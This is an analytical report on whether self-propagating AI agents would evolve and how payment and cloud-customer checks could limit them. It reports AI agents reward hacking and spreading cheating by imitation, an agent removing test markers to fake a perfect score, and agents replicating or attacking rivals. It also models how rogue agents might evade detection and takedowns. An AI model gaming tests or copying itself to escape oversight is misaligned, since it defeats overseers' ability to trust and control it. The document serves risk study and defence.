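Selection explains the improvement, but the researchers chose the score and their algorithm did the copying, so a warrior could not succeed by finding another way to multiply. The language model also received no information about how its warriors had lost. An AI agent that could examine its own failures might therefore improve more through deliberate revision than these results suggest.

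### How much copying error can a lineage survive?

A lineage needs some copying errors to adapt, but too many will destroy it. Claus Wilke and colleagues used Avida in 2001 to show that the mutation rate can also determine which of two programs wins. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, with the mutation rate four times as high in one population of each pair. In 12 pairs, the main program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. Yet in all 12, the slower program won when the two competed at a high enough mutation rate.

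The slower programs were more robust, meaning that a random change was less likely to damage them. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest", because a small step makes little difference on a flat hilltop but a large one on a sharp peak. A simplified formula for how quickly a program produces working copies is

r × e^(−Uf)

where r is its copying speed, U is the average number of mutations in each copy, and f is the share of mutations that are fatal. Suppose that program A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as B, but 60 per cent of mutations are fatal to A and only 20 per cent to B. A wins if copies average less than about one mutation each, and B wins above that. Among AI agents, frequent careless edits would similarly favour instructions that still worked after small changes.

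Selection determined which programs won these contests, but the experimenters set the mutation rate. In Tierra, two populations died out after their programs had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. The error rate per instruction had stayed the same, so each copy of a longer program had more errors. Ray suggests that the programs could probably no longer copy themselves accurately.

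Hintze tested whether language models could evolve by reproducing themselves. Most of the experiments used tiny models, with at most 1.2 million parameters. Each model inherited a short text that was both a program for training a new model and the data from which the new model learned to write the text out again. Mistakes in the new model's copy became mutations in the next generation.

In one experiment, a population of 100 models competed, each with a fixed budget of 40 trillion calculations for training itself and producing offspring. Each offspring took one trillion. The first model used 15.6 trillion on training, leaving enough for 24 offspring. Only about 5.5 per cent of these were exact copies, or 1.3 per model. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen to 92 per cent, and the average model left about 20. Two mutations, which made the models larger and their learning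 faster, had spread through the whole population.

That was selection for accurate copying, and it worked because a model succeeded only if its offspring could also reproduce. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by speed alone. A mutant that barely trained its own model took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. The mutant succeeded because of the selection rule, since outside the experiment a program does not become a parent just by being quick.

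The same study followed single lineages for up to 300 steps. Selection preserved the parts that affected a lineage's success, while the rest slowly changed. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success, and by the end it could answer questions on only 84 of them. An instruction meant to restrain an AI agent could decay in the same way if agents copied it imperfectly and it did not help them multiply.

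Another lineage learned to play a simple game of catching falling blocks and reached a perfect score in 107 steps. Hintze directed the mutations mainly at the part of the text that controlled the game, and expected adaptation to be much slower otherwise. The same search worked about as fast without a language model, so the result is due more to the set-up than to any special ability of language models to evolve.

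Random changes to the weights worked badly. Hintze started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, and at the highest rate most died out. Twelve populations survived at that rate through a mutation that switched off further mutation, so they copied themselves exactly but could no longer adapt. At every rate, the surviving models improved only slightly at the game, from 50 per cent to an average of 57 to 60 per cent.

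Teaching was also a slow and lossy way for a real language model to reproduce. A new model trained on samples from Qwen3-0.6B, which is small by current standards, recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Producing the samples and training the new model took about two days on a modern data-centre processor. Copying the weights file would be faster and lose nothing, so a lineage that can copy the file will probably outcompete one that has to teach its offspring.

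Random copying errors are therefore unlikely to be an important source of variation in large AI agents. Hintze suggested that a lineage could instead copy its weights exactly and then pass on what it learned from later training, but did not test this.

### Agents that reproduced without instructions

Populations of language-model agents can also grow without evolving. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid. The design resembled Sugarscape, a simulation of simple agents that compete for food. Each agent used energy every turn, gained 50 units when it reached a food source, and died when its energy ran out. It could use 150 units to create another agent.

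In an experiment with plentiful food, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced even though their instructions did not tell them to survive or reproduce, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 turns. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce, which the model might have absorbed from human writing.

The set-up offers a simpler explanation. The agents' instructions listed reproduction as an option and stated what it required. Each turn, an agent had to move in one of four directions, stay put or reproduce. A program choosing at random would reproduce one time in six, so with enough food its population might grow too. The researchers compared the agents' movements with a random walk but made no such comparison for reproduction. When the AI Security Institute tested models for self-replication without listing it as an option, it saw no spontaneous attempts.

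Selection is not needed to explain the result either. All the agents in that experiment ran the same model under the same rules, and the researchers did not test whether offspring inherited their parents' habits. Some agents reproduced as soon as they had 150 units and others saved much more first, but this difference was heritable only if their offspring did the same.

Scarcity changed how some models behaved. In another test, two agents started with 20 units each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, while the two Claude models never did. When the researchers told GPT-4o, in one added sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game, its rate fell to 16.7 per cent. The published percentages are all consistent with six trials per condition. In that case, attacks fell from five to one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about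 8 per cent of the time.

These models are now old, and some behaved in opposite ways under the same rules. The experiment is better evidence that training and instructions affect a model's behaviour than that language models share a survival instinct. A population could still grow because its agents tend to choose to reproduce when they can, whatever the reason for that tendency.

### Cheating that spread by example

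Behaviour can also spread through a group whose size does not change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. Agents were told not to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the problem. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

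When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling teams that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it. The sentence therefore explains most of the cheating in the first round.

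Agents then imitated the cheating they saw. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw one cheated. Seeing a cheat showed agents a method that worked, and an acceptance label also suggested that they were allowed to use it.

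Vaid then arranged agents in 12 networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid told one agent in each network to cheat from the start. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. Part of the rise in cheating may have come from seeing correct code fail, because in a separate test 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

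Every agent had fixed weights, and none gained or lost offspring by cheating, so selection played no part. Imitation can change a group within a few rounds, faster than selection, which requires some lineages to outgrow others. A harmful habit could therefore become common in a population of AI agents even if it slightly reduced their ability to multiply.

It is less clear how long such a habit would last. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Notes did pass on a useful skill in Anthropic's tests on unfamiliar hardware, so what agents write down may determine what their successors inherit.

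Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without them. The warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite being warned. If agents learn from each other, defenders may be able to influence a population through what its members read as well as by removing them.

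### From sealed worlds to the internet

The artificial life experiments relied on very short generations. Tierra's first program needed about 800 instructions to copy itself, and the longest run lasted 2.86 billion instructions. In a run of that length, a full memory of 375 programs could go through roughly 9,000 generations in about two days on Ray's larger computers. In the first section's example, a unit lasts five weeks on average, which allows only about ten generations a year. Palisade's agents copied themselves in under an hour, so generations on stolen servers could be much shorter, but only if the agents kept finding new targets.

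Failed copies also did little harm in these experiments. In the early generations of Hintze's population, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce, yet the population recovered. In the rented-compute example, starting a unit cost $1,841. If nine in ten new units failed after spending that money, each working one would cost more than $18,000. Agents would therefore have a strong reason to test changes before paying to run them, and this testing would reduce the role of selection.

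The experimenters also supplied most of the mutations. Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate random changes, because almost any change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. AI agents can edit their own instructions, so the rate and quality of their changes would depend on the agents. The Core War experiment suggests that sensible edits are more likely to work than random ones, which might partly make up for having fewer generations.

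Another difference is that the simulated worlds provided everything a program needed. Tierra's simulator gave every program processor time, and an agent in the Sugarscape-style study could reproduce by choosing a word from a list. Each time a real agent reproduced, it would have to find a computer and either pay for it or break into it. Selection in the simulations could not favour skill at overcoming these obstacles, because they did not exist there. The experiments were sealed for good reason. Ray used a simulated computer partly because programs evolving on real machines might turn into viruses that were hard to eradicate, and Hintze's models had no network access.

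No one in these experiments tried to wipe out the programs. Tierra's reaper removed old and faulty programs, but it did not target weaknesses that successful ones shared. Tierra's parasites, which depended on hosts being common, and the growing list of opponents in Core War were more like defenders. Neither resembles a company repairing a huge number of devices at once, as Deutsche Telekom did after a Mirai attack disrupted its customers' routers. A repair on that scale might wipe out a population before it could adapt, or it might leave a few unaffected variants. None of the experiments tested which is more likely.

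## Which traits would be selected, and how quickly?

Natural selection can change a population of AI agents only through differences that copies inherit. Copied weights are identical, so a language model that reproduces only by copying them cannot evolve, as Hintze concludes. Variation would have to come from changes to the weights before copying, or from something else passed to the copy.

| What copies inherit | How differences arise | How reliably copies would keep them |
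|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | A unit moves to another company's model or another open-weight model | Almost perfectly, while the model remains available |
| Instructions | An agent or a person edits the text | Perfectly, until the next edit |
| Memory and notes | Each unit has different experiences | Poorly, if units summarise or discard old notes |
| Tools | Units write or find different software | Well, though a tool may not work on a new machine |
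| Retrained weights | A unit trains its model further before copying it | Perfectly, but the training is expensive |

The last column contains expectations, since nobody has measured inheritance in a real population of agents. Inheritance matters because unreliable copying can cancel an advantage. Suppose one line in a persona's instructions gives the units that carry it 10 per cent more successors than other units. If agents rewrite their instructions and more than one copy in 11 loses the line, it will gradually disappear.

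Agents can also share notes and tools with units that are not their descendants. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection has less effect when lineages share improvements. A useful method can then spread without its inventor's lineage growing, much as cheating spread by imitation in Vaid's networks.

### How fast a useful variant spreads

The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional advantage in reproduction that one variant has over another per generation. If s is 0.1, units with the variant leave 11 successors for every ten that other units leave. Let x be the variant's share of the population. Its odds, x/(1 − x), grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation, so after t generations

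ln[x_t/(1 − x_t)] = ln[x_0/(1 − x_0)] + t ln(1 + s)

When s is small, ln(1 + s) is nearly equal to s, so a variant's log-odds rise by about s each generation. To grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, its log-odds must rise by 9.19, which takes about 92 generations with an advantage of 10 per cent (or 96 without the approximation). Most of the change happens in the middle of that period. The variant has only about 9 per cent of the population after 23 generations, but half after 46.

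| Length of a generation | Time to go from 1 to 99 per cent |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, if agents copied as fast as in Palisade's tests and never had to search for targets | 4 days |
| 3 days | 9 months |
| 5 weeks, the average life of a unit in the first section's example | 9 years |

A 1 per cent advantage would take about ten times as long to spread. Small advantages would therefore rarely matter in a slow population, because the available models and defences would change first.

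Larger advantages are possible, especially from switching models. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about five times as often as Opus 4.5, released three months earlier. If that led to five times as many successors, a variant that had switched models could grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about six generations. The advantage would be smaller in a real population if finding targets was the main difficulty, because the tests supplied the targets.

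These calculations describe averages, but most new variants would die out by chance while they were rare. Suppose a population has stopped growing, so that an ordinary unit leaves one successor on average, while a unit with the variant leaves 1.1. If units add successors one at a time and disappear at random, a variant that starts with one unit dies out 91 per cent of the time, so a useful edit would have to occur about 11 times, on average, before it became established. A variant that starts with ten units dies out 39 per cent of the time, and a person who gave the same edit to a hundred units at once would remove nearly all of this risk. J. B. S. Haldane's 1927 calculation, which assumes that the number of offspring varies less, gives a variant that starts with one unit about twice the chance of survival.

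Luck matters more when many units disappear together, as when a provider closes a stolen account they share. A useless or slightly harmful instruction can also become common if it is in the same file as a very useful one, because a unit usually copies its instructions as a whole.

### Redesign could be much faster

Agents that can examine their own failures don't have to wait for a chance edit to improve them. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare natural selection with inherited learning and deliberate redesign. Units choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. The chance that the first action succeeds suddenly rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

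In the long run, the fastest-growing lineage is now one in which 60 per cent of units choose the first action. A lineage that always made the same choice would eventually die out. At the start, one unit in 10,000 belongs to a lineage with the best mix, and the others still follow the old mix. The table gives the average time the population takes to recover 99 per cent of the growth it lost.

| How the population adapts | Generations | Time at three days each |
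|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 | 14 months |
| Units also learn and pass on what they learn | 22 | 9 weeks |
| Units also test one redesign per generation | 6.2 | 19 days |
| Units also test ten redesigns per generation | 3.9 | 12 days |

Selection is slow here mainly because the best lineage starts very rare. The results also depend on the generous assumptions that each redesign moves behaviour in the right direction, closing up to half of the remaining gap, and that an evaluator always picks the best redesign.

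Lo and Zhao also studied what happens when the evaluator has the wrong target. Agents then move quickly towards the wrong behaviour, and testing more redesigns speeds this up. Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep versions that score well. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect fabricated tool use.

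A self-propagating agent could easily choose the wrong target, because it cannot quickly measure the right one. It can see how much it earned this week, but it might need months to find out whether an edit led to more surviving successors. Natural selection would eventually correct such an error, but slowly if the error was small. In Lo and Zhao's example, if the agents aimed for a 55 per cent share instead of 60, a lineage with the right share would have an advantage of only about 0.5 per cent per generation. It would need about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, or 15 years at three days per generation.

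Redesign could also make a lineage worse. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing each one receives. A system's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants, so one that does well itself can still lose if it designs poor successors. Average success need not rise over time and can fall to zero. Harris proves that average success approaches the highest level within reach if success has an upper limit and every system has at least a fixed minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. AI agents could easily meet the second condition by keeping their old files.

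People can also redesign agents. Malware developers and botnet operators already update their programs within days or weeks, faster than blind selection could change them. Selection would probably have the most effect on traits that nobody was trying to change, and on which of several competing designs survived.

### Low cost and varied hardware

Selection for low running costs would be strongest among agents that barely earned enough to reproduce. In the earlier example of rented compute, an agent with one average-priced job a week had $172 left after paying $460 in rent. A variant that needed 10 per cent less compute would have $218 left and could start 27 per cent more new units at the same cost per unit. With two jobs a week, the same saving would allow only 6 per cent more.

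In Hintze's experiments, selection for lower computing needs cut the computation one lineage of tiny models used for each copy more than 20,000-fold. The lineage lost its attention layer, which language models normally use to relate words to one another, because it could copy its text without one. A working agent could not cut its computation so drastically, since a smaller model gains nothing if it loses customers or fails to install successors. Units on stolen compute pay no rent, so needing less computation would help them mainly by letting them run on smaller machines.

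A lineage that could use varied hardware would have more machines to run on. Hajime and the Mirai botnets both grew sharply when they gained access to new kinds of device. Judging by Lo and Zhao's model, such a lineage would also be less likely to die out. If owners or manufacturers fixed every machine of one kind, a lineage that depended on that kind would disappear, while one spread across several kinds would lose only some of its units. Biologists call this bet-hedging.

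Selection might not favor versatility, because an agent may need a larger model or more tools to cope with unfamiliar devices, and specialists could do better on the most common ones. In the Core War experiments, a collection of specialists did far better against human designs than a typical specialist did alone. A population could therefore become varied without any single agent becoming versatile.

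### How heavily should a unit use its machine?

Roy Anderson and Robert May gave the standard answer for diseases in 1982. They wrote the reproduction number of a parasite as

R = βS/(α + b + v)

where S is the number of susceptible hosts and β is the rate at which the parasite spreads to them. The infection ends when the host dies of the disease, at rate α, dies of something else, at rate b, or recovers, at rate v. If harming the host brought no benefit, the mildest strain would always win. But faster reproduction inside a host often increases both transmission and harm, and then the most successful strain can be one of intermediate severity.

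Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years less deadly strains were the most common, partly because the rabbits they infected survived longer and so had more time to pass them on. Very mild strains did not take over, because rabbits recovered from them sooner. The common strains still killed most infected rabbits, so selection for less deadly strains doesn't necessarily make a parasite harmless.

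For an agent on stolen compute, α would be the rate at which owners notice the extra load and remove the agent. As an invented example, suppose a unit that uses a share a of its machine's capacity adds 0.6√a new units a week while free machines are plentiful, and has a weekly loss rate of 0.05 + 0.45a. Heavier use then helps it spread, with diminishing returns, but also makes owners more likely to notice it.

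| Share of the machine used | New units a week | Weekly losses | Reproduction number | Weekly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 5.5% | 1.1 | 0.6% |
| 11% | 0.20 | 10% | 2.0 | 10% |
| 44% | 0.40 | 25% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 50% | 1.2 | 10% |

While free machines are plentiful, selection favours the fastest-growing variant, which uses 44 per cent of its machine. Once free machines become scarce, the variant with the highest reproduction number wins because it can persist with the fewest of them. It uses only 11 per cent of its machine. A population could therefore evolve towards fast growth and heavy machine use while it is young, then towards lighter use once it is established.

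This prediction holds only if heavier use helps units spread, which may not be true of AI agents. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out in a correction that natural selection favours a virus's ability to spread, not the harm it does as such. Slammer caused disruption because it searched for targets so fast, but a unit that uses its machine heavily to mine cryptocurrency might not spread any faster. Rival programs could also remove the benefit of restraint by taking over lightly used machines, as in the earlier model of evictions.

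### Cooperation and willingness to copy

If larger groups are better at acquiring computers, lineages whose members help one another would have an advantage. Biologists often describe the evolution of such help with Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping when rb > c. Here c is how much reproduction the helper loses, b is how much the recipient gains, and r measures how closely related they are. Between identical copies r is 1, so selection favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

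Selection could also undermine cooperation. A single edited line might make a unit accept help without giving any, and other units could exclude that unit only if they recognised the change. The parasites in Tierra spread because hosts could not block them. Units that shared money or accounts would also be more likely to disappear together, so a lineage of independent units might last longer even if it grew more slowly.

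Selection would favour a disposition to make copies more strongly than any other trait, since units without it leave no successors. Suppose that a company loses control of 1,000 agents and only ten of them copy themselves. Those ten add 0.3 units each a week, as in the first section's example, and every agent has a weekly loss rate of 20 per cent. The population would fall to about 90 in 18 weeks and could appear to be dying out, but it would then start to grow. By week 31, about 99 per cent of its roughly 215 members would be copiers.

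Selection can favour willingness to copy only if agents differ in that willingness and pass the difference on. If all 1,000 agents ran the same model with the same instructions, there might be no copiers among them. In Palisade's tests, counting refusals as failures, Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy in 27 per cent of runs and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in only 7 per cent. Slightly more than half of this gap, measured as a ratio, came from the larger model refusing more often. Selection could therefore favour lineages that used the more willing model, even if no model's weights changed.

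A criminal's instruction to make copies would have the same effect as a disposition to make them, as long as each copy inherited the instruction. The AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts at replication, which is reassuring about how such a population might begin but less informative about which agents would remain after many generations.

### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument about selection among AI systems, from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development as a whole and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

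Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that helps an agent or its relatives propagate, often at the expense of others, even if the agent has no selfish intention. Cooperation among copies would still count as selfish if it harmed everyone else.

Hendrycks supports the premise about AI development with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are essentially those in the first section. AI systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and some become more widely used than others. Competition between companies and between armed forces then pressures them to adopt whatever works best. They would give AI more autonomy and weaken safety measures that slowed it down, and so lose control over which systems spread.

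Boudry and Friederich object that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and can select for docility. Companies and customers could likewise favour obedient AI, even in a highly competitive market. Engineers can also foresee some effects of a change and redesign a system from scratch, whereas natural selection normally works through many small, undirected changes.

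In a paper that Boudry quotes, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels replied that the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. They argued that selecting AI for intelligence could reduce developers' control over it, whereas selecting animals for milk or fur does not affect farmers' control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than people without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is a poor guide to agents that can run commands and spend money.

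Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and that tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite Palisade's experiment as evidence that uncontrolled evolution may be near. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because Palisade told the agents to spread and chose easy targets.

This dispute matters less for self-propagating agents than for AI products, because it is mainly about how close AI development is to producing systems that reproduce and compete without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich accept that such systems would be very dangerous, at least if they were superintelligent. A self-propagating population would reproduce and compete in this way whether or not it was superintelligent. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that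 regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when an AI system has become able to evolve.

Hendrycks's other premise is less certain for such a population. One argument for it is that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. It will do better if it breaks the law only when this is safe, but it has to judge the risk well. Suppose that, in the first section's example, crime lets units add 20 per cent more successors a week but raises weekly losses from 20 to 30 per cent. The reproduction number then falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the law-abiding variant outcompetes the criminal one.

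Hendrycks also expects several AI generations to pass within a few minutes, which would give selection enormous power. Generations that short may be possible for programs evolving inside one computer, but probably not for agents that have to find a machine for each successor.

Past training would also slow any drift towards selfishness. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into their ancestors. AI agents could keep the traits they were trained to have even longer, because exact copies of the weights preserve them. This protection would end if a lineage retrained its model or switched to one without the same restraints.

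### Customers and defenders as selective forces

Some selection pressures would favour agents that people find useful. A unit that has to earn its rent needs satisfied customers, and one that breaks a provider's rules may lose its account. Lawful companies also make more copies of agents that do good work and follow instructions.

Following a customer's instructions can help a unit reproduce, but obeying a shutdown order ends its lineage unless copies survive elsewhere. Customers and providers also reward the behaviour they can see. In Harris's model, capability and deception both increase if people give more computing to systems that are capable and to systems that deceive them about their ability. Harris suggests that objective tests might reduce this risk. Boudry is more optimistic and argues that deception currently puts AI systems at a disadvantage because companies retrain models when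 they discover it.

Defenders can unintentionally select for resistance, much as antibiotics do. If each takedown removes 90 per cent of ordinary units but only half of a variant that starts at 1 per cent of the population, the variant's share rises to about 5 per cent after one takedown and 56 per cent after three. But if the population started with 1,000 units and could not regrow between takedowns, only about two would be left, so resistance becomes a lasting problem only if survivors have time to multiply.

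How defenders remove units could also affect how much harm the survivors do. In the earlier example, the variant with the highest reproduction number used 11 per cent of its machine. If owners became twice as likely to act on heavy use, so that the loss rate was 0.05 + 0.9a, the best share would fall to 6 per cent. If they instead reset machines more often regardless of use, so that the loss rate was 0.10 + 0.45a, it would rise to 22 per cent. This is because a unit that will soon lose its machine anyway gains less from restraint. Both measures would reduce the highest possible reproduction number from 2.0 to 1.4.

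## Could payment systems and customer checks limit rented compute?

An agent that rents compute needs customers who can pay it, a way to hold money, and a supplier that will accept it as a customer. Payment companies and cloud providers could therefore act against many agents at once without finding each one. Card networks did something similar to sellers of counterfeit goods in 2011 and 2012, and badly damaged part of that trade. Current rules would hurt self-propagating agents much less, because they cover few small customers and only some cryptocurrency payments.

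### What makes a good chokepoint

A service that many units use is a good place to intervene if only a few companies run it, because defenders have to persuade only those companies. But the effect will be brief if the units can quickly switch to another supplier.

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) compared the services that spammers depended on. It measured the harm from losing a service as the cost of replacing it plus the income lost in the meantime. Over three months in 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam emails. They visited the websites, identified the businesses behind those selling medicines, software and replica luxury goods, and placed over 100 orders.

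Only 13 banks appeared in the card records for 76 of these purchases. The researchers weighted the businesses by how much spam advertised them and found that three banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the goods. Domain names and hosting were also concentrated, but spammers could replace them far more easily.

| Service | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains | Less than $1 each in bulk |
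| Web hosting | 100 internet addresses hosted the sites that over 80% of the spam led to | Between half a cent and 20 cents for a hijacked machine |
| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the goods | At least five days, set-up fees, and a deposit held back from sales |

The researchers kept buying for another four months. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared, which suggests that few banks were willing to take these sellers as customers.

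Pressuring those banks directly would have been slow, partly because the sales may have been legal in the countries where the banks operated. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks could instead refuse certain card payments to them. Investigators could update the list of banks after a few undercover purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account.

### What happened when the card networks acted

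In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured what happened when companies put a version of this idea into practice. Over two years, the researchers tried to buy from 40 sales programmes, which ran online shops and paid spammers a commission. Of the 676 attempts, 429 succeeded, and the payments went through 30 banks.

Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and that November some brand owners began a campaign of complaints. They bought counterfeit versions of their own products, and the card network traced each payment to the seller's bank. The bank then had to act or face fines. In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

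The table shows what happened the next time the researchers bought from a seller after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Next purchase from the same seller | After 185 accounts with no complaint | After 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Did not succeed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. They barely affected the share of sellers that could no longer take payments, at least during the study. Changing banks was still expensive, because a bank that accepts risky customers typically holds back 10 per cent of their sales for three to six months. A seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

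Counterfeit software sellers did worse. Later purchases failed in six of the 16 cases where a software account received complaints, compared with eight of the 44 where it did not. The groups are small enough that chance could explain the difference, but the sellers' messages support the researchers' conclusion that the trade had collapsed. "The sun is setting on the OEM era", one wrote on a Russian-speaking forum, using the trade's name for this software. A week later, a forum member reported that all the software programmes had closed.

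McCoy and colleagues attribute this to one large manufacturer, which persistently complained about every software seller and every new account the sellers opened. A Latvian bank that some of the sellers used was also in a financial crisis at about the same time, so the complaints may not explain all the disruption. Pharmacies were more profitable and faced less thorough complaints, and more of them survived.

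Sellers also adapted. Some disguised what they sold, and two software sellers kept using the same banks by dropping the products of the company that was complaining. Others lost many sales by trying to screen out undercover buyers. After one pharmacy programme began asking new customers for photo identification, an advertiser complained that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through.

These sellers depended on card networks because their customers wanted to pay by card. Agents that sell work to the public would have the same weakness, so payment companies could cut off some of their income. Cutting off their spending looks harder, because an agent only needs one compute supplier that will take its money.

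### Cryptocurrency and stablecoins

Some of the software sellers tried Bitcoin after losing their card payments, and by all accounts it failed. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because few shoppers in 2012 knew how to use Bitcoin, while an agent can easily learn to use a cryptocurrency wallet.

Later evidence is less encouraging for defenders. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) studied services that knock websites offline for a fee. Researchers reported the services' accounts to PayPal, and this disrupted payments to most of the 23 they analysed. But the researchers had to keep watching for new accounts, and the pressure pushed the services towards Bitcoin.

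Stablecoins have since made cryptocurrency more practical for paying regular bills. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually one dollar, so its price should be steadier than Bitcoin's. Unlike Bitcoin, stablecoins have issuers that can intervene. The largest can freeze the coins in a wallet without knowing who owns it, but somebody must first identify the wallet as suspicious.

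The main American law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, takes effect on 18 January 2027. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, set out draft identity checks for stablecoin issuers' customers in *Proposed Rule to Implement GENIUS Act Customer Identification Program Requirements* (2026). An issuer would have to collect each customer's name, address, identification number, and date of birth or, for a company, date of formation. It would also have to verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time and decide in advance when a failed check should lead it to close the account or report the customer.

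The public could comment on the proposed customer identification rule for stablecoin issuers until 21 August (Federal Register, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026), and no final version appears to have followed by early December. A separate proposal from April covers money laundering and sanctions (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished its other stablecoin rules in October but left these subjects for later (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

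Even if the identity rule becomes final, it will miss many users. Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026) reports that it would cover only people who deal directly with an issuer. Regulators provisionally rejected a requirement to identify every holder because they considered it unworkable. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) notes that a coin may pass through several wallets before anyone tries to exchange it for dollars. An issuer might therefore know the first and last owners but none of those in between.

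Rules on transfers could fill part of this gap, but countries are moving in different directions. In November 2026, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on more cross-border payments and extend the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. Since the end of 2024, the European Union has required crypto companies to pass on sender and recipient details for transfers of any size. The EU requirement helps only when a regulated company handles the payment. When a payment passes directly between two private wallets, the business that sells the compute is often best placed to check identity.

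### Customer checks by cloud companies

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers. The idea began with President Trump's 2021 order to address foreign cyberattacks. According to the National Law Review, the proposal also drew on President Biden's 2023 order on AI and would have let the department restrict access to American cloud services.

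Companies would have had a year to set up their checks, as Mondaq explains. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks. The department could have inspected a company's checks when investigating foreign misuse, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

The proposal has not become a general requirement to identify cloud customers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That March, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not enacted, and no final rule appears to have followed.

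The department issued a narrower rule in November 2026. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, so a foreign data centre could rent American chips to companies that could not legally import them, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), said in its announcement that the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on chip exports.

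The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks on who owns or controls them.

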